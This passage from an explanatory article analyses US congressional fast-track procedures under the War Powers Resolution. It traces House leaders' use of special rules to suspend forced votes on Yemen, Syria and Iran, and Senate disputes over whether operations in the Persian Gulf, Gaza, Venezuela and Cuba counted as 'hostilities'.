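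After that, any senator who favors the measure can move to discharge the committee. The Senate debates the motion for an hour, split between the two party leaders, and decides it by majority vote. The discharge motion avoids the uncertainty that section 7 leaves about missed deadlines, and Anderson notes that drafters of later fast tracks have preferred this approach.

The committee's one way to prevent a discharge motion is to report a resolution on the same matter, after which senators can no longer discharge another. The committee could therefore report a version it prefers and keep the sponsor's in committee, although the sponsor could still try to amend the reported text on the floor.

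A senator can then move to take up the measure. Senators cannot debate this motion, which removes the first opportunity for a filibuster. In February 2020, senators needed unanimous consent to discuss whether to take up a resolution on Iran. They then voted 51 to 45 to take it up.

Debate on the measure itself lasts at most 10 hours, including time spent on motions and appeals, and a majority can shorten it. Opponents cannot send the measure back to committee. Final passage takes a simple majority.

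The 1976 law prohibited amendments, but section 1013 allows them. The 10-hour limit applies to "debate", a word that the Senate has read narrowly in other fast-track procedures. Senators might therefore be able to keep offering amendments and voting on them one after another, without discussion, after the 10 hours end.

If the President vetoes the measure, the Senate can debate the veto for up to 20 hours. The House follows its ordinary rules. Section 1013 barely addresses what happens if the chambers pass different texts, and it sets no deadline for the House to act.

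### Yemen, December 2018

The Senate first passed a measure under this procedure on December 13, 2018, 35 years after Congress created the procedure. The measure, S.J.Res. 54, directed the President to remove American forces from hostilities in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were fighting the Houthi movement with American support.

The day before, senators had to deal with the fact that the resolution could be amended. Senate rules do not generally require amendments to be germane, meaning related to the subject of the measure. With debate limited to 10 hours, a war powers resolution was therefore an attractive way to pass unrelated legislation. In principle, a senator could have attached a tax bill to it and avoided a filibuster.

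The majority leader, Mitch McConnell, asked the presiding officer several questions about how fast tracks work. The officer replied that most of the statutes creating them ban amendments or restrict what they can contain. He said the Senate gives up unlimited debate and amendment, and the 60-vote threshold that goes with them, in return for a more predictable process.

Bob Corker of Tennessee, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, then raised a point of order that amendments to these measures must be germane. The Senate had never considered the question, so the presiding officer put it to a vote instead of ruling. Senators upheld the point of order, 96–3. Supporters of the resolution had as much reason as its opponents to want the limit, since unrelated amendments could have reduced its support or overwhelmed it.

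Corker's point of order, as printed in the Congressional Record, cites section "1546(a)" of Title 50. That is the first paragraph of section 7, which sets out the procedure for concurrent resolutions. The 1983 procedure is in section 1546a. The Congressional Research Service treats the citation as a mistake and thinks the Senate could choose to extend the requirement to concurrent resolutions.

Germane amendments can still change a resolution considerably. According to Anderson, amendments in the Yemen debates of 2018 and 2019 addressed issues including which military activities the measure covered and what counted as "hostilities". A majority that does not want to vote against withdrawal can use such amendments to narrow the resolution.

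Senators have mostly used the procedure as a basis for negotiation, as the House has with section 7. When the next Yemen resolution, S.J.Res. 7, came up in March 2019, they agreed by unanimous consent to discharge the committee, debate the measure for two hours and consider three specified amendments. By June 2025 the Senate had passed three measures under the 1983 law: the two Yemen resolutions and the 2020 resolution on Iran.

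S.J.Res. 54 never got a vote in the House, where the majority had also been using special rules to suspend section 7 for Yemen. It died when that Congress ended three weeks later. Democrats, whose leaders supported a withdrawal, then took control of the House, and both chambers approved S.J.Res. 7. President Trump vetoed it, and Congress did not override the veto. Anderson reports that the coalition behind the withdrawal effort later wrote limits on certain activities into annual defense legislation, which Trump accepted because he needed the rest of the bill.

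### Each chamber can force a vote on a different measure

The two procedures now stand side by side in the U.S. Code, but they do not fit together.

| | Section 7 procedure (1973) | 1983 procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Concurrent resolution | Joint resolution or bill |
| Chambers with a fast track | House and Senate | Senate only |
| Time in committee | 15 calendar days | 10 calendar days, not counting long adjournments |
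| Floor debate | Vote due within three days | Up to 10 hours |
| Amendments | Statute does not address them | Allowed, but must be germane |
| President's role | None | Can sign or veto |
| Legal force | Doubtful | Law, if enacted |

A House member who wants to end a war over the leadership's objections can force a vote only on a concurrent resolution, whose legal force is doubtful. A senator can force a vote on a joint resolution, which would bind the President if enacted, but the House does not have to take it up if the Senate passes it. Supporters in the House would need the leadership's help or a discharge petition with 218 signatures to bring it to a vote.

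So majorities in both chambers can oppose the same war without passing the same measure. In the spring of 2026, the Senate voted 50–47 to discharge a joint resolution on Iran, and two weeks later the House passed a concurrent resolution, 215–208. Those 215 members would have been three short of the 218 needed to bring the Senate's resolution to the House floor by petition.

Both chambers adopted a concurrent resolution on Iran later in 2026, but hostilities continued. The Congressional Research Service had reported that some observers thought a President would be unlikely to continue a war for long once both chambers had voted for withdrawal, whatever the resolution's legal status.

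Even if a joint resolution passes both chambers, a President who wants to continue the war will veto it. If every member votes on the override, he needs only 34 senators or 146 representatives to sustain the veto. No fast track can change that, because the Constitution sets the number of votes needed to override a veto.

The House could fix its side of the mismatch without a new law by adopting a simple resolution that gives joint resolutions on ending hostilities the same privileged status that section 7 gives concurrent ones. But House leaders would have to schedule that change, and it would reduce their control over the floor.

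## Yemen, 2018: two House rules that removed the right to a vote

In late 2018 the House twice suspended section 7, the only way for members who wanted to end American involvement in Yemen to force a vote. The United States had helped the Saudi-led coalition with targeting, logistics and aircraft refueling since 2015, without authorization from Congress. The members' case depended on this help counting as participation in hostilities, and House Republican leaders disputed that it did.

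### The bargain of 2017

Ro Khanna, a first-term California Democrat, introduced H.Con.Res. 81 in September 2017 to direct the President to withdraw U.S. forces from the war in Yemen. Doug Collins, a Georgia Republican, asked for unanimous consent to delay section 7 rather than suspend it, so that it would apply to the resolution on the same terms but no earlier than November 2, according to the bill tracker LegiList. Khanna or any of his allies could have objected, but they let the request go through and used the extra weeks to negotiate.

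The compromise was H.Res. 599, a simple resolution that the House passed on November 13, 2017, by 366 votes to 30. It acknowledged that American forces were refueling coalition aircraft and stated that Congress had not authorized force against the parties to Yemen's civil war. It did not direct the President to do anything. Khanna gave up a vote on withdrawal that he might well have lost, and in return the House stated on record that it had not approved this part of the war.

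Both sides had something to offer in 2017 because Khanna could still insist on his own vote. A year later the leadership stopped bargaining.

### A rule for a bill about wolves

Khanna tried again on September 26, 2018, with H.Con.Res. 138. The politics of the war changed over the next seven weeks. Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, who had called for an end to the war, and the Trump administration announced that American planes would stop refueling the coalition. Democrats won the House in the midterm elections and were due to take control in January. By mid-November the resolution had more than 80 cosponsors from both parties, including Steny Hoyer, the second-ranking House Democrat.

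The Rules Committee met on November 13, as the House returned from its election break, to write a special rule for the Manage Our Wolves Act, which would have taken the gray wolf off the endangered species list in the 48 contiguous states. The fourth and last section of the rule, H.Res. 1142, was a single sentence providing that the provisions of section 7 "shall not apply to House Concurrent Resolution 138".

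Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat present, moved to strike the sentence and lost 2–6, according to the House Rules Committee's *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 6784)* (2018). Five of the committee's thirteen members did not vote. No larger group voted on the suspension alone in November.

The full House debated the rule the next day. Dan Newhouse, a Washington Republican who managed it on the floor, gave two reasons for the Yemen clause, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 6784, Manage Our Wolves Act* (2018). He said forcing a vote then was "unnecessary" because Democrats would soon run the House and could hold whatever hearings and votes they liked. He also argued that the resolution rested on a mistake, because the United States had stopped the support that Khanna wanted to end and was not involved in hostilities.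 Even if both chambers adopted it, he said, the Defense Department would not have to change anything.

Newhouse's second reason is an argument for voting against the resolution, but it does not explain why the House should avoid voting. If Khanna's resolution plainly failed to qualify for the fast track, an opponent could have raised a point of order against it, and the leadership would not have needed to suspend the fast track. The argument about timing is easier to defend, since a newly elected majority has a better claim to decide than a defeated one. But it depended on the delay doing little harm, and Khanna and McGovern cited United Nations warnings of imminent famine in Yemen.

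The House adopted the rule, 201–187, with 42 members not voting. The Intercept (2018) described the vote as largely along party lines, which matches the printed names: 15 Republicans voted against the rule and six Democrats for it.

The clause had a partial precedent. The Somalia rule of 1993, passed under a Democratic majority, had also suspended section 7, but it brought a Somalia resolution to the floor at the same time, so members got a vote before they lost the right to demand another. Democrats nonetheless called the 2018 clause "unprecedented", including McGovern and Khanna on the floor and Steny Hoyer's office in its notice to members that day. McGovern was more careful when he said that either a privileged resolution or "a negotiated substitute" had always reached the floor before, but Khanna got neither in 2018.

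### A rule for the farm bill

The November rule named a single resolution, so supporters could get around it by introducing another. They introduced H.Con.Res. 142 on November 29. LegiScan's page *US HCR142* (2018) lists 104 Democrats and five Republicans as sponsors. By the method in the Rules Committee Republicans' 2010 guide, the Foreign Affairs Committee had until December 13 to report the resolution. After that, any member could have moved to discharge it.

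On December 12, the House adopted a special rule for debating the final version of the farm bill. The second section of the rule, set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1176* (2018), suspended section 7 of the War Powers Resolution for the rest of that Congress for any concurrent resolution on Yemen introduced under section 5. Supporters could no longer get around the suspension by filing a new resolution. The summary of the rule in the House Rules Committee's *Conference Report to accompany H.R. 2* (2018) lists the Yemen provision last of six items, after details such as how to divide the hour of debate.

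This time Newhouse mainly argued that a decision was "premature" because members would receive a classified briefing on Yemen the next day. If they learned something that called for action, he said, the House could respond quickly. McGovern pointed out that the rule suspended the fast track until January whatever the briefing revealed, so members who changed their minds on December 13 would still need the leadership's permission to act.

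Pete Sessions of Texas, the chairman of the Rules Committee, was more direct about the purpose. He told colleagues "I did make that decision" and said it prevented "not debate, but a vote", according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of Conference Report on H.R. 2* (2018). He added that the House would be in session all the following week and would address Yemen "if the facts of the case warrant", but the House never held the vote.

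The rule passed 206–203. Eighteen Republicans opposed it and five Democrats supported it: Jim Costa of California, Al Lawson of Florida, Collin Peterson of Minnesota, Dutch Ruppersberger of Maryland and David Scott of Georgia. The rule would have failed if any two of them had voted no. Peterson was the senior Democrat on the Agriculture Committee and had helped negotiate the farm bill. The House passed the bill later that day, 369–47.

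### How one vote decided two questions

The gap between those two tallies shows why the farm bill was useful. Few members wanted to be responsible for delaying it. Newhouse put into the record a letter of support that he said 489 organizations had signed, including farm bureaus and growers' associations from around the country. Members who wanted both the farm bill and a vote on Yemen had to decide how to vote on a rule that would bring up one and block the other.

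The House's standing rules do not let members who oppose one part of a special rule demand a separate vote on it, and the member managing the rule can refuse to allow amendments. Opponents' one chance to amend the rule is to defeat the previous question, a motion to end debate and vote directly on the rule. If that motion fails, opponents gain control of the floor and can offer an amendment.

On December 12 the motion passed, 220–191. Every Republican who voted supported it, including all 18 who voted against the rule itself a few minutes later. If those 18 had opposed the motion, it would have failed, 202–209.

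Republicans who opposed the suspension had a reason not to vote against the motion. McGovern had announced that if it failed, he would bring up a bill funding the rest of the government through September. His proposed amendment added two sections to the rule and left the Yemen section in place. Defeating the motion would therefore have given Democrats the floor for a fight over spending, with no assurance of a vote on Yemen.

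In November and December, the full House took three recorded votes that affected the right to a vote on Yemen, but none was on Yemen alone. The November vote also decided whether to debate a bill on wolves. In December, the House voted on whether to keep control of the floor and then on whether to take up the farm bill. The rules' titles revealed little about their effect on Yemen. The November title mentioned wolves and arrangements for the week of Thanksgiving.

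Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, argued in a floor speech, *Congress Continues to Exceed Lowest Expectations* (2018), that many members had voted for the November suspension "without even knowing it". He predicted that those who did know would tell people at home, "I had to vote for the farm bill. Sorry."

That excuse is weaker than it sounds, since nearly all Democrats voted against the rule and then for the farm bill. If the rule had failed, the Rules Committee could have written another without the Yemen section, as McGovern urged, and the House would probably have lost a day or two. But defeating a special rule embrarrasses the majority's leaders, so the suspension could pass if enough members cared more about avoiding that embarrassment than about Yemen.

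### Did the farm bill rule break the law?

Massie mainly argued that the December farm bill rule violated both the Constitution and the War Powers Resolution of 1973. He said that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and that the rule took away the House's right to decide where American soldiers go. He also said the leadership was refusing to follow the War Powers Resolution's deadlines. He was especially troubled that the rule covered resolutions nobody had introduced yet.

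The constitutional half of this charge is weaker. The Constitution gives the war power to Congress as a body. It does not entitle an individual member to a vote on a particular day or require a chamber's rules to make it easy to force one. A House majority could still have taken up Yemen in December 2018 through another special rule, though members had no other practical route because the three weeks left in that Congress were too short for an ordinary discharge petition.

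To defend the rules under the statute, House leaders could first cite the yeas-and-nays exception in section 7, which lets the House set aside the deadlines by a recorded vote. The House had adopted both rules by roll call, and in each it had determined that the deadlines would not apply.

This works better for the November rule than for the December one. The November rule dealt with one resolution that was already before the committee, which seems to be the situation the exception was written for. The December rule applied in advance to any resolution on Yemen and set aside all of section 7, including the conference deadlines that the exception does not cover.

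In November McGovern demanded "the yeas and nays" on the rule, the procedure named in the Constitution, which one-fifth of the members present can order. In December he demanded "a recorded vote", which exists under the House's own rules and needs the support of one-fifth of a quorum. Members vote on the same machines in both cases and the Record prints their names either way, so it is hard to take seriously the very literal objection that the House never decided the matter by the yeas and nays in December. Still, the votes show how little the exception requires. Both roll calls took place because McGovern, who opposed the suspensions, asked for them after the presiding officer had announced that the ayes appeared to have won on a voice vote.

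The leadership did not need the exception, because the House controls its own procedure. At the start of each Congress, the House adopts its rules by simple resolution, including the procedures that statutes have created. Section 7 therefore applied in 2018 partly because that same House had adopted it in January 2017, and the House could suspend it by another simple resolution.

The leading case on this power is *United States v. Ballin*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1892. House members had been blocking business by sitting in the chamber without voting, which left too few votes to show a quorum. In 1890 the House adopted a rule that let the clerk count them as present. Under that rule it passed a bill on duties for worsted cloth by 138 votes to none, reaching the quorum of 166 only by counting 74 members who were present but did not vote. An importer who had to pay the higher duty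 argued that the bill had never properly passed.

The Court upheld the rule. It held that a chamber may not use its rules to ignore constitutional limits or violate fundamental rights, and that there should be a reasonable relation between the method a rule adopts and the result it seeks. Within those limits, the chamber may choose its own rules. The Court added that the power to make rules is not exhausted by being used once, but is "a continuous power, always subject to be exercised by the house". The House can therefore drop a procedure it adopted in an earlier year.

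*Ballin* does not fully answer Massie's argument, because it concerned an ordinary House rule, and section 7 is part of a law that both chambers passed over a President's veto. The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* partly supports him. Chief Justice Burger wrote that repealing or amending a statute takes the same steps as enacting one, and the House took none of those steps when it adopted the farm bill rule. But that rule did not change the statute's text and affected only the House's internal business, and Burger accepted that one chamber can act alone on such matters.

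Unlike the National Emergencies Act, section 7 does not state that either chamber may change the procedure. A defender of Massie could argue that Congress meant the yeas-and-nays exception to be the only way to depart from it. That is a fair reading of the text, but it would matter only if a statute could take away a power that the Constitution gives to each chamber separately.

Scholars have argued about the broader question of whether a legislature can bind its successors. In *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule took the unusual position that nothing in the Constitution forbids it. In *Using Statutes to Set Legislative Rules* (2003), Aaron-Andrew Bruhl concluded that when Congress puts procedures in statutes, each chamber remains free to depart from them on its own. Congressional practice fits Bruhl's view much better. For decades, both parties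 have used special rules to set aside statutory procedures on subjects from budgets to trade.

A court would be unlikely to settle the matter. In *Metzenbaum v. FERC* (1982), probably the closest precedent, the federal appeals court in Washington left it to the House to decide whether it had followed the fast track in a 1976 law on an Alaskan gas pipeline. But courts sometimes enforce a chamber's rules when breaking them harms someone outside Congress. In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), for example, the Supreme Court threw out a witness's contempt conviction because a House committee had ignored its own rule on when to hear testimony in private.

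Massie and Khanna were in a different position because they had lost only a chance to vote. The Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that members of Congress generally cannot sue over a loss of legislative power shared by all their colleagues. In 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., dismissed a suit by House Republicans against proxy voting because the Constitution protects legislative acts from being questioned in court.

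Massie was therefore probably wrong that the rule was illegal, and even if he was right, he almost certainly had no remedy. His other complaints do not depend on the law. The December rule took away a right before anyone knew what members would want to use it for, and it was part of a measure that most of them had other reasons to support.

### What the farm bill rule did not block

The day after the farm bill rule passed, the Senate approved S.J.Res. 54, its own measure to end American involvement in Yemen. The rule did not keep the Senate's measure off the House floor.

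Section 2 of the rule covers only "a concurrent resolution". S.J.Res. 54 was a joint resolution, and so was H.J.Res. 142, a Yemen measure that the index of the Congressional Record lists as introduced in the House on November 29. Joint resolutions had no fast track in the House, so Republican leaders could keep both off the floor without taking any action.

Some of the confusion comes from how people described the rule. McGovern told the House that it turned off the fast track for "all Yemen resolutions", and the House manual's chapter on *Statutory Legislative Procedures* refers to "any measure related to a specified country". Neither description is exactly wrong, because section 7 covered only concurrent resolutions, but a reader could easily think they include the Senate's measure.

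The rule prevented members from forcing a vote on H.Con.Res. 142 within days of the Senate's action. Adopting it would have had doubtful legal force, but it would have made it much harder for House leaders to leave the Senate's joint resolution without a vote. It is uncertain whether enough members would have supported it. Khanna said dozens of Republicans would have joined the Democrats, but only five Republicans had put their names to H.Con.Res. 142, and some of the 18 who opposed the farm bill rule may have done so for other reasons.

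In 2019, the leaders of the new Democratic majority wanted a vote on Yemen, so the House did not need the fast-track procedure. It passed a joint resolution on Yemen, H.J.Res. 37, on February 13 and the Senate's S.J.Res. 7 on April 4, considering both under special rules.

### Democrats in the majority

Democrats took control of the House on January 3, 2019, three weeks after the farm bill rule. That day they adopted the provision that bars opponents from tabling a motion to discharge a war powers measure. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Proceedings in the 116th Congress (2019-2020)* (2019) describes the provision as a clarification. That seems right, because the Republican guide of 2010 had already stated that such a motion could not be tabled.

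The ban on tabling covers discharge motions under both section 6, on authorizing a war, and section 7. As a separate order, it lasts for one Congress unless the next House renews it. Democrats renewed it in 2021, and Republicans did in 2023 and 2025. The ban doesn't help when a special rule suspends the section 7 fast track, because members then have no privileged motion to protect.

The same Democratic majority suspended section 7 eleven months later. On November 21, 2019, Tulsi Gabbard, a Hawaii Democrat then running for President, introduced H.Con.Res. 77, which directed the removal of American forces from unauthorized hostilities in Syria. On December 4 the House adopted H.Res. 739, a special rule for a bill against insider trading. Section 2 of the rule, printed in the Congressional Record, allowed only Gabbard to move to discharge her resolution on December 11, with 20 minutes of debate.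 Under section 2(b), section 7 would not apply to the resolution for the rest of that Congress, which had more than a year to run.

Nobody gave a reason for section 2(b) in the floor debate. Ed Perlmutter of Colorado, who managed the rule for the Democrats, mentioned the December 11 date but not the suspension. Rob Woodall of Georgia, speaking for the Republicans, opposed the rule because he wanted votes on benefits for military widows and on the annual defense bill. The section's most likely purpose was to set the timing and limit Gabbard to one attempt.

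That was more than Khanna received in 2018, but the rule guaranteed only a motion to discharge and made no provision for what would follow. If Gabbard had won that motion, section 7 would no longer have required the House to vote on the resolution itself. LegiScan's *US HCR77* (2019) lists no action after December 4, so the motion apparently never came to a vote.

A month later the House suspended section 7 again, this time for Iran. On January 9, 2020, after an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, the House took up H.Con.Res. 83 under a special rule, H.Res. 781. The rule allowed two hours of debate and a vote on the resolution. Its second section suspended section 7 for "a measure respecting Iran" for the rest of the Congress, which had nearly a year left.

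McGovern, by then chairman of the Rules Committee, managed this rule. When he presented it, he described the terms of debate but not the suspension, according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H. Con. Res. 83, Iran War Powers Resolution* (2020). Tom Cole of Oklahoma, now the committee's senior Republican, complained that the text had arrived about 45 minutes before the committee met. He proposed that the House "just follow the War Powers Resolution" and let the Foreign Affairs Committee work within the law's deadlines. Fourteen months earlier, Cole had voted against McGovern's motion to strike the Yemen clause from the wolves rule, then moved to send that rule to the floor.

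| Special rule | Majority | What it exempted from section 7 | What else it brought up | Vote on the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.Res. 293, November 1993 | Democratic | Somalia resolutions, for the rest of the year | The Somalia resolution | Yes |
| H.Res. 1142, November 2018 | Republican | H.Con.Res. 138, on Yemen | A bill on wolves | No |
| H.Res. 1176, December 2018 | Republican | All concurrent resolutions on Yemen, for about three weeks | The farm bill | No |
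| H.Res. 739, December 2019 | Democratic | H.Con.Res. 77, on Syria, for about 13 months | An insider trading bill, and one day for a discharge motion | None listed |
| H.Res. 781, January 2020 | Democratic | All measures on Iran, for nearly a year | The Iran resolution | Yes |

The House manual lists one more suspension, on March 8, 2023, under a Republican majority.

The Somalia and Iran rules are easier to defend than the others. Each gave members a direct vote on the operation and then kept the House from having to repeat it. But the Iran suspension would still have been in force if fighting had resumed that summer, and a member who wanted another vote on a concurrent resolution would have had to ask the leadership for it. Democrats had raised the same objection in 1999, when Republicans proposed suspending the fast track for Yugoslavia for 20 months.

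## Senate disputes over which resolutions qualify

House leaders have avoided votes on wars by changing the rules. In the Senate, a single objection can usually prevent such a change, so opponents of war powers resolutions have instead argued that particular resolutions do not qualify for the fast track. If they succeed, the resolution becomes an ordinary measure that a filibuster can stop.

The 1983 procedure covers measures that require the removal of American forces "engaged in hostilities" abroad without congressional authorization. Most disputes have been about whether there were any hostilities, but one resolution lost fast-track status because of unrelated language and another because of a single verb.

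| Measure | Objection | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.J.Res. 305, Persian Gulf, 1988 | No hostilities | Senate, 54–31 | Lost the fast track |
| H.J.Res. 37, Yemen, 2019 | Unrelated language on anti-Semitism | Senate parliamentarian, reportedly | Senate started again with S.J.Res. 7 |
| H.Con.Res. 83, Iran, 2020 | "Terminate" instead of "remove" | No Senate vote | Senate acted on its own joint resolution |
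| S.J.Res. 89, Gaza pier, 2024 | No hostilities | Senate, 48–46 | Discharge motion fell |
| S.J.Res. 98, Venezuela, January 2026 | No hostilities | Senate, 50–50, with the Vice President breaking the tie | Lost the fast track after winning a discharge vote |
| S.J.Res. 124, Cuba, April 2026 | No hostilities | Senate, 51–47 | No vote on discharge |

### The Persian Gulf, 1987–88

In July 1987 the Navy began escorting Kuwaiti oil tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq War. President Reagan maintained that the War Powers Resolution did not apply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Refuses to Invoke War Powers Act*. In September, Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, and Brock Adams, a Washington Democrat, proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill to force him to invoke it. The Senate killed the amendment, 50–41. In October senators voted 54–44 for a milder text,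 which Voteview describes as requiring a report on the operation without setting a time limit.

Opponents of the escorts also tried the fast track in 1987 and 1988, but both times other senators objected that American forces were not in hostilities. The 1988 measure, Adams's S.J.Res. 305, would have set a deadline for ending the escorts, and the Reagan administration's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1988) threatened a veto. The Senate upheld the objection, 54–31, so Reagan did not need to veto the measure.

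American and Iranian forces had fought a naval battle in the Gulf that April. A senator could argue that the battle was over and that occasional clashes did not mean the whole operation counted as hostilities, but the opposite view was at least as easy to defend. Party loyalty does not fully explain the result. Republicans held only 46 seats, so at least eight Democrats must have voted to uphold the objection.

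### Yemen, 2019: an amendment that was hard to oppose

When the House took up H.J.Res. 37 in February 2019, Republicans argued that American help for the Saudi-led coalition did not count as hostilities. Michael McCaul of Texas, the senior Republican on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the word had always meant American troops in live-fire combat, according to the Congressional Record's *Removal of United States Armed Forces from Hostilities in Yemen*. Eliot Engel of New York, the committee's Democratic chairman, replied that Congress did not have to accept the Defense Department's definition. The resolution's own definition included the refueling of planes on their way to bomb Houthi fighters.

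McCaul's argument did not persuade the Democratic majority, but Republicans had another way to hinder the resolution. At the time, opponents could use a motion to recommit to propose a final amendment just before the House voted on passage. Republicans used one to add language about combating anti-Semitism. No member voted against the motion, and the House then passed the amended resolution.

H.J.Res. 37 lost its fast track in the Senate because of the addition. The Congressional Research Service, relying on press reports, says the Senate parliamentarian found the new language "too unrelated to the content of the underlying resolution". The Senate did not act on the resolution and passed S.J.Res. 7 instead, so the House had to vote on Yemen again before the measure could go to President Trump, who vetoed it.

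The tactic worked because supporters of withdrawal had no good way to resist it. The House requires amendments to be germane, so a Democrat could have tried to block the amendment, but only by objecting to a statement against anti-Semitism. Members could also vote for both the amendment and withdrawal and feel that they had supported each.

In 2019 the amendment delayed the effort by several weeks, because the Senate had its own resolution ready and the Congress had nearly two years left. The same amendment in the last weeks of a Congress could have ended the effort. The House prevented a repeat in 2021 by barring amendments from motions to recommit, though a later House could allow them again.

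### Iran, 2020: "terminate" or "remove"

H.Con.Res. 83, which the House adopted after the killing of Qasem Soleimani, directed the President to "terminate" the use of American forces in hostilities against Iran. The Senate treated it as unprivileged because section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution concerns resolutions directing that forces be "removed". Robert Menendez of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, contested that treatment.

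The wording of the 1973 law provides a respectable argument for the strict reading. When the 60-day limit expires, the President must "terminate" the use of force, but under section 5(c) he must remove the forces. Lawyers often presume that a legislature means something different when it changes its wording.

It is hard to see a difference here, though, because American forces that stop taking part in hostilities are no longer in them, wherever they are stationed. The Congressional Research Service has since written that a concurrent resolution does not need any specific language to qualify. Senators have also applied the distinction inconsistently to joint resolutions. The Gaza resolution of 2024 called for the "termination" of a military operation, and the main clause of the Venezuela resolution of 2026 directed the President to "terminate" the use of force. The senators who objected to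 those two measures based their objections on the absence of hostilities, not on the verb.

The Senate passed its own joint resolution on Iran in 2020, and Trump vetoed it. H.Con.Res. 83 was the one measure that did not need his signature, but under the strict reading of section 5(c), supporters could not force a Senate vote on it.

### The Gaza pier, 2024

In 2024 the American military built a floating pier off Gaza to deliver humanitarian aid. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced S.J.Res. 89 to end the operation. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, did not want a vote on the pier, but Cruz said that under the War Powers Resolution Schumer "can't block the vote", according to The Algemeiner's *Ted Cruz to Push Resolution Forcing Biden to Abandon Floundering Gaza Humanitarian* (2024).

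Cruz was only partly right. On July 11 he moved to discharge the Foreign Relations Committee, and the Senate debated his motion. The committee's chairman, Ben Cardin of Maryland, then made a point of order that the resolution was not entitled to privilege because American troops were not engaged in hostilities. The presiding officer put the question to the Senate instead of ruling on it, as the Congressional Record's *Motion to Discharge--S.J. Res. 89* (2024) shows. Senators upheld the point of order, 48–46, and Cruz's motion fell without a vote.

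Cruz said that attackers had fired on the pier twice, that three service members had been injured in the operation, and that a Defense Department spokesperson had described the area as "an active war zone". Cardin answered that nobody disputed the fighting in Gaza. The question, he said, was whether American troops were taking part in it, and they were there to help deliver food and water. The spokesperson's remark does not settle that question, since troops can be in danger without being in hostilities, but the attacks are stronger evidence for Cruz's position.

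Cardin had a stronger case when he complained that Cruz was using the fast track for another purpose. Cruz wanted a vote on a House bill to send weapons to Israel and offered to withdraw his resolution if Democrats allowed it. He also told senators to treat the vote on the pier as a vote on the weapons. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, voted against Cardin's objection but shared some of his concern. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *War Powers* (2024), Moran warned colleagues not to use the procedure whenever they disliked the people receiving American aid.

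### Venezuela, January 2026

On January 3, 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, already had a resolution in committee, S.J.Res. 98, to remove American forces from hostilities "within or against Venezuela". On January 8 the Senate voted 52–47 to discharge it under the 1983 procedure, according to Congress Docket's action log. The five Republicans who voted for discharge were Susan Collins, Josh Hawley, Lisa Murkowski, Rand Paul and Todd Young.

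Six days later, Kaine moved to take up the resolution. Jim Risch of Idaho, now the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, objected that it was not entitled to privilege, in exactly the words Cardin had used about the pier. The presiding officer again left the decision to the Senate. The vote was 50–50, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie in favor of the objection.

Risch argued that the resolution would order the President to stop "something that isn't happening", according to the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). About 200 troops had spent less than two hours in Venezuela and fought for 27 minutes. Risch said that Trump would have to report to Congress again if he sent forces back, and Congress could act then. Risch had asked the administration to confirm that the operation was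 over. The night before the vote, Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied that there were "no U.S. Armed Forces in Venezuela", according to The American Conservative.

Kaine pointed out that Rubio had not answered Risch's question. Risch had asked him to confirm that the operation had ended and that American personnel were no longer involved in hostilities, but Rubio said only that there were no troops in Venezuela. The resolution covered hostilities "against" Venezuela as well as "within" it, and Kaine listed American strikes on boats, a naval blockade and the seizure of Venezuelan oil. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said 35 strikes on alleged drug boats had killed at least 120 people. Risch described the seizures of vessels as sanctions enforcement.

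Risch was right that it makes little sense to order the end of a raid that is already over, but this was equally true on January 8, when the Senate used the fast track to discharge the same resolution. Hawley and Young changed sides between the two votes. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Prevails in Halting Venezuela War Powers Measure in Senate* (2026) reported that Trump had made "fiery phone calls" to the Republicans who voted for discharge. Young attributed his switch to Rubio's promise that the President would seek authorization from Congress under certain conditions, according to The Washington Times (2026). That promise might be a good reason to think the resolution unnecessary, but it has no bearing on whether American forces were in hostilities on January 14.

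Risch's reading would also make the fast track almost useless for short operations. A two-hour raid ends long before a committee's 10 days run out. A President who orders a series of brief attacks could tell Congress after each one that nothing is left to end.

Republicans raised the objection again on April 28, against Kaine's S.J.Res. 124, on Cuba. The United States was blocking fuel shipments to the island, mainly with the Coast Guard. Rick Scott of Florida objected before senators could vote on discharge, and the Senate upheld his objection, 51–47. Kaine argued that the War Powers Resolution was also meant to cover imminent hostilities, so that Congress could stop a war before it started. The law does mention imminent hostilities in its rules for the President's reports, but the 1983 fast track refers only to forces "engaged in hostilities". Kaine's better argument was that the blockade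 was already a use of force, and that Americans would certainly see it that way if another country did the same to them.

### How an undefined word changes the vote

The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". In its 1973 report on the bill, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said it had chosen the word because it was somewhat broader than "armed conflict" and included confrontations in which nobody had fired yet but there was a clear danger of fighting. The Cuban blockade might well qualify under that reading. According to Engel, the Pentagon in 2019 limited the word to situations in which American troops were firing at an enemy, which might exclude troops who come under fire but do not shoot back.

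The presiding officer had no settled definition to apply to the resolutions on the pier, Venezuela or Cuba, and put each objection to a vote. A simple majority decided each objection, the same threshold for passing the resolution itself. Senators therefore knew, when they voted on whether a measure qualified, how the result would affect it.

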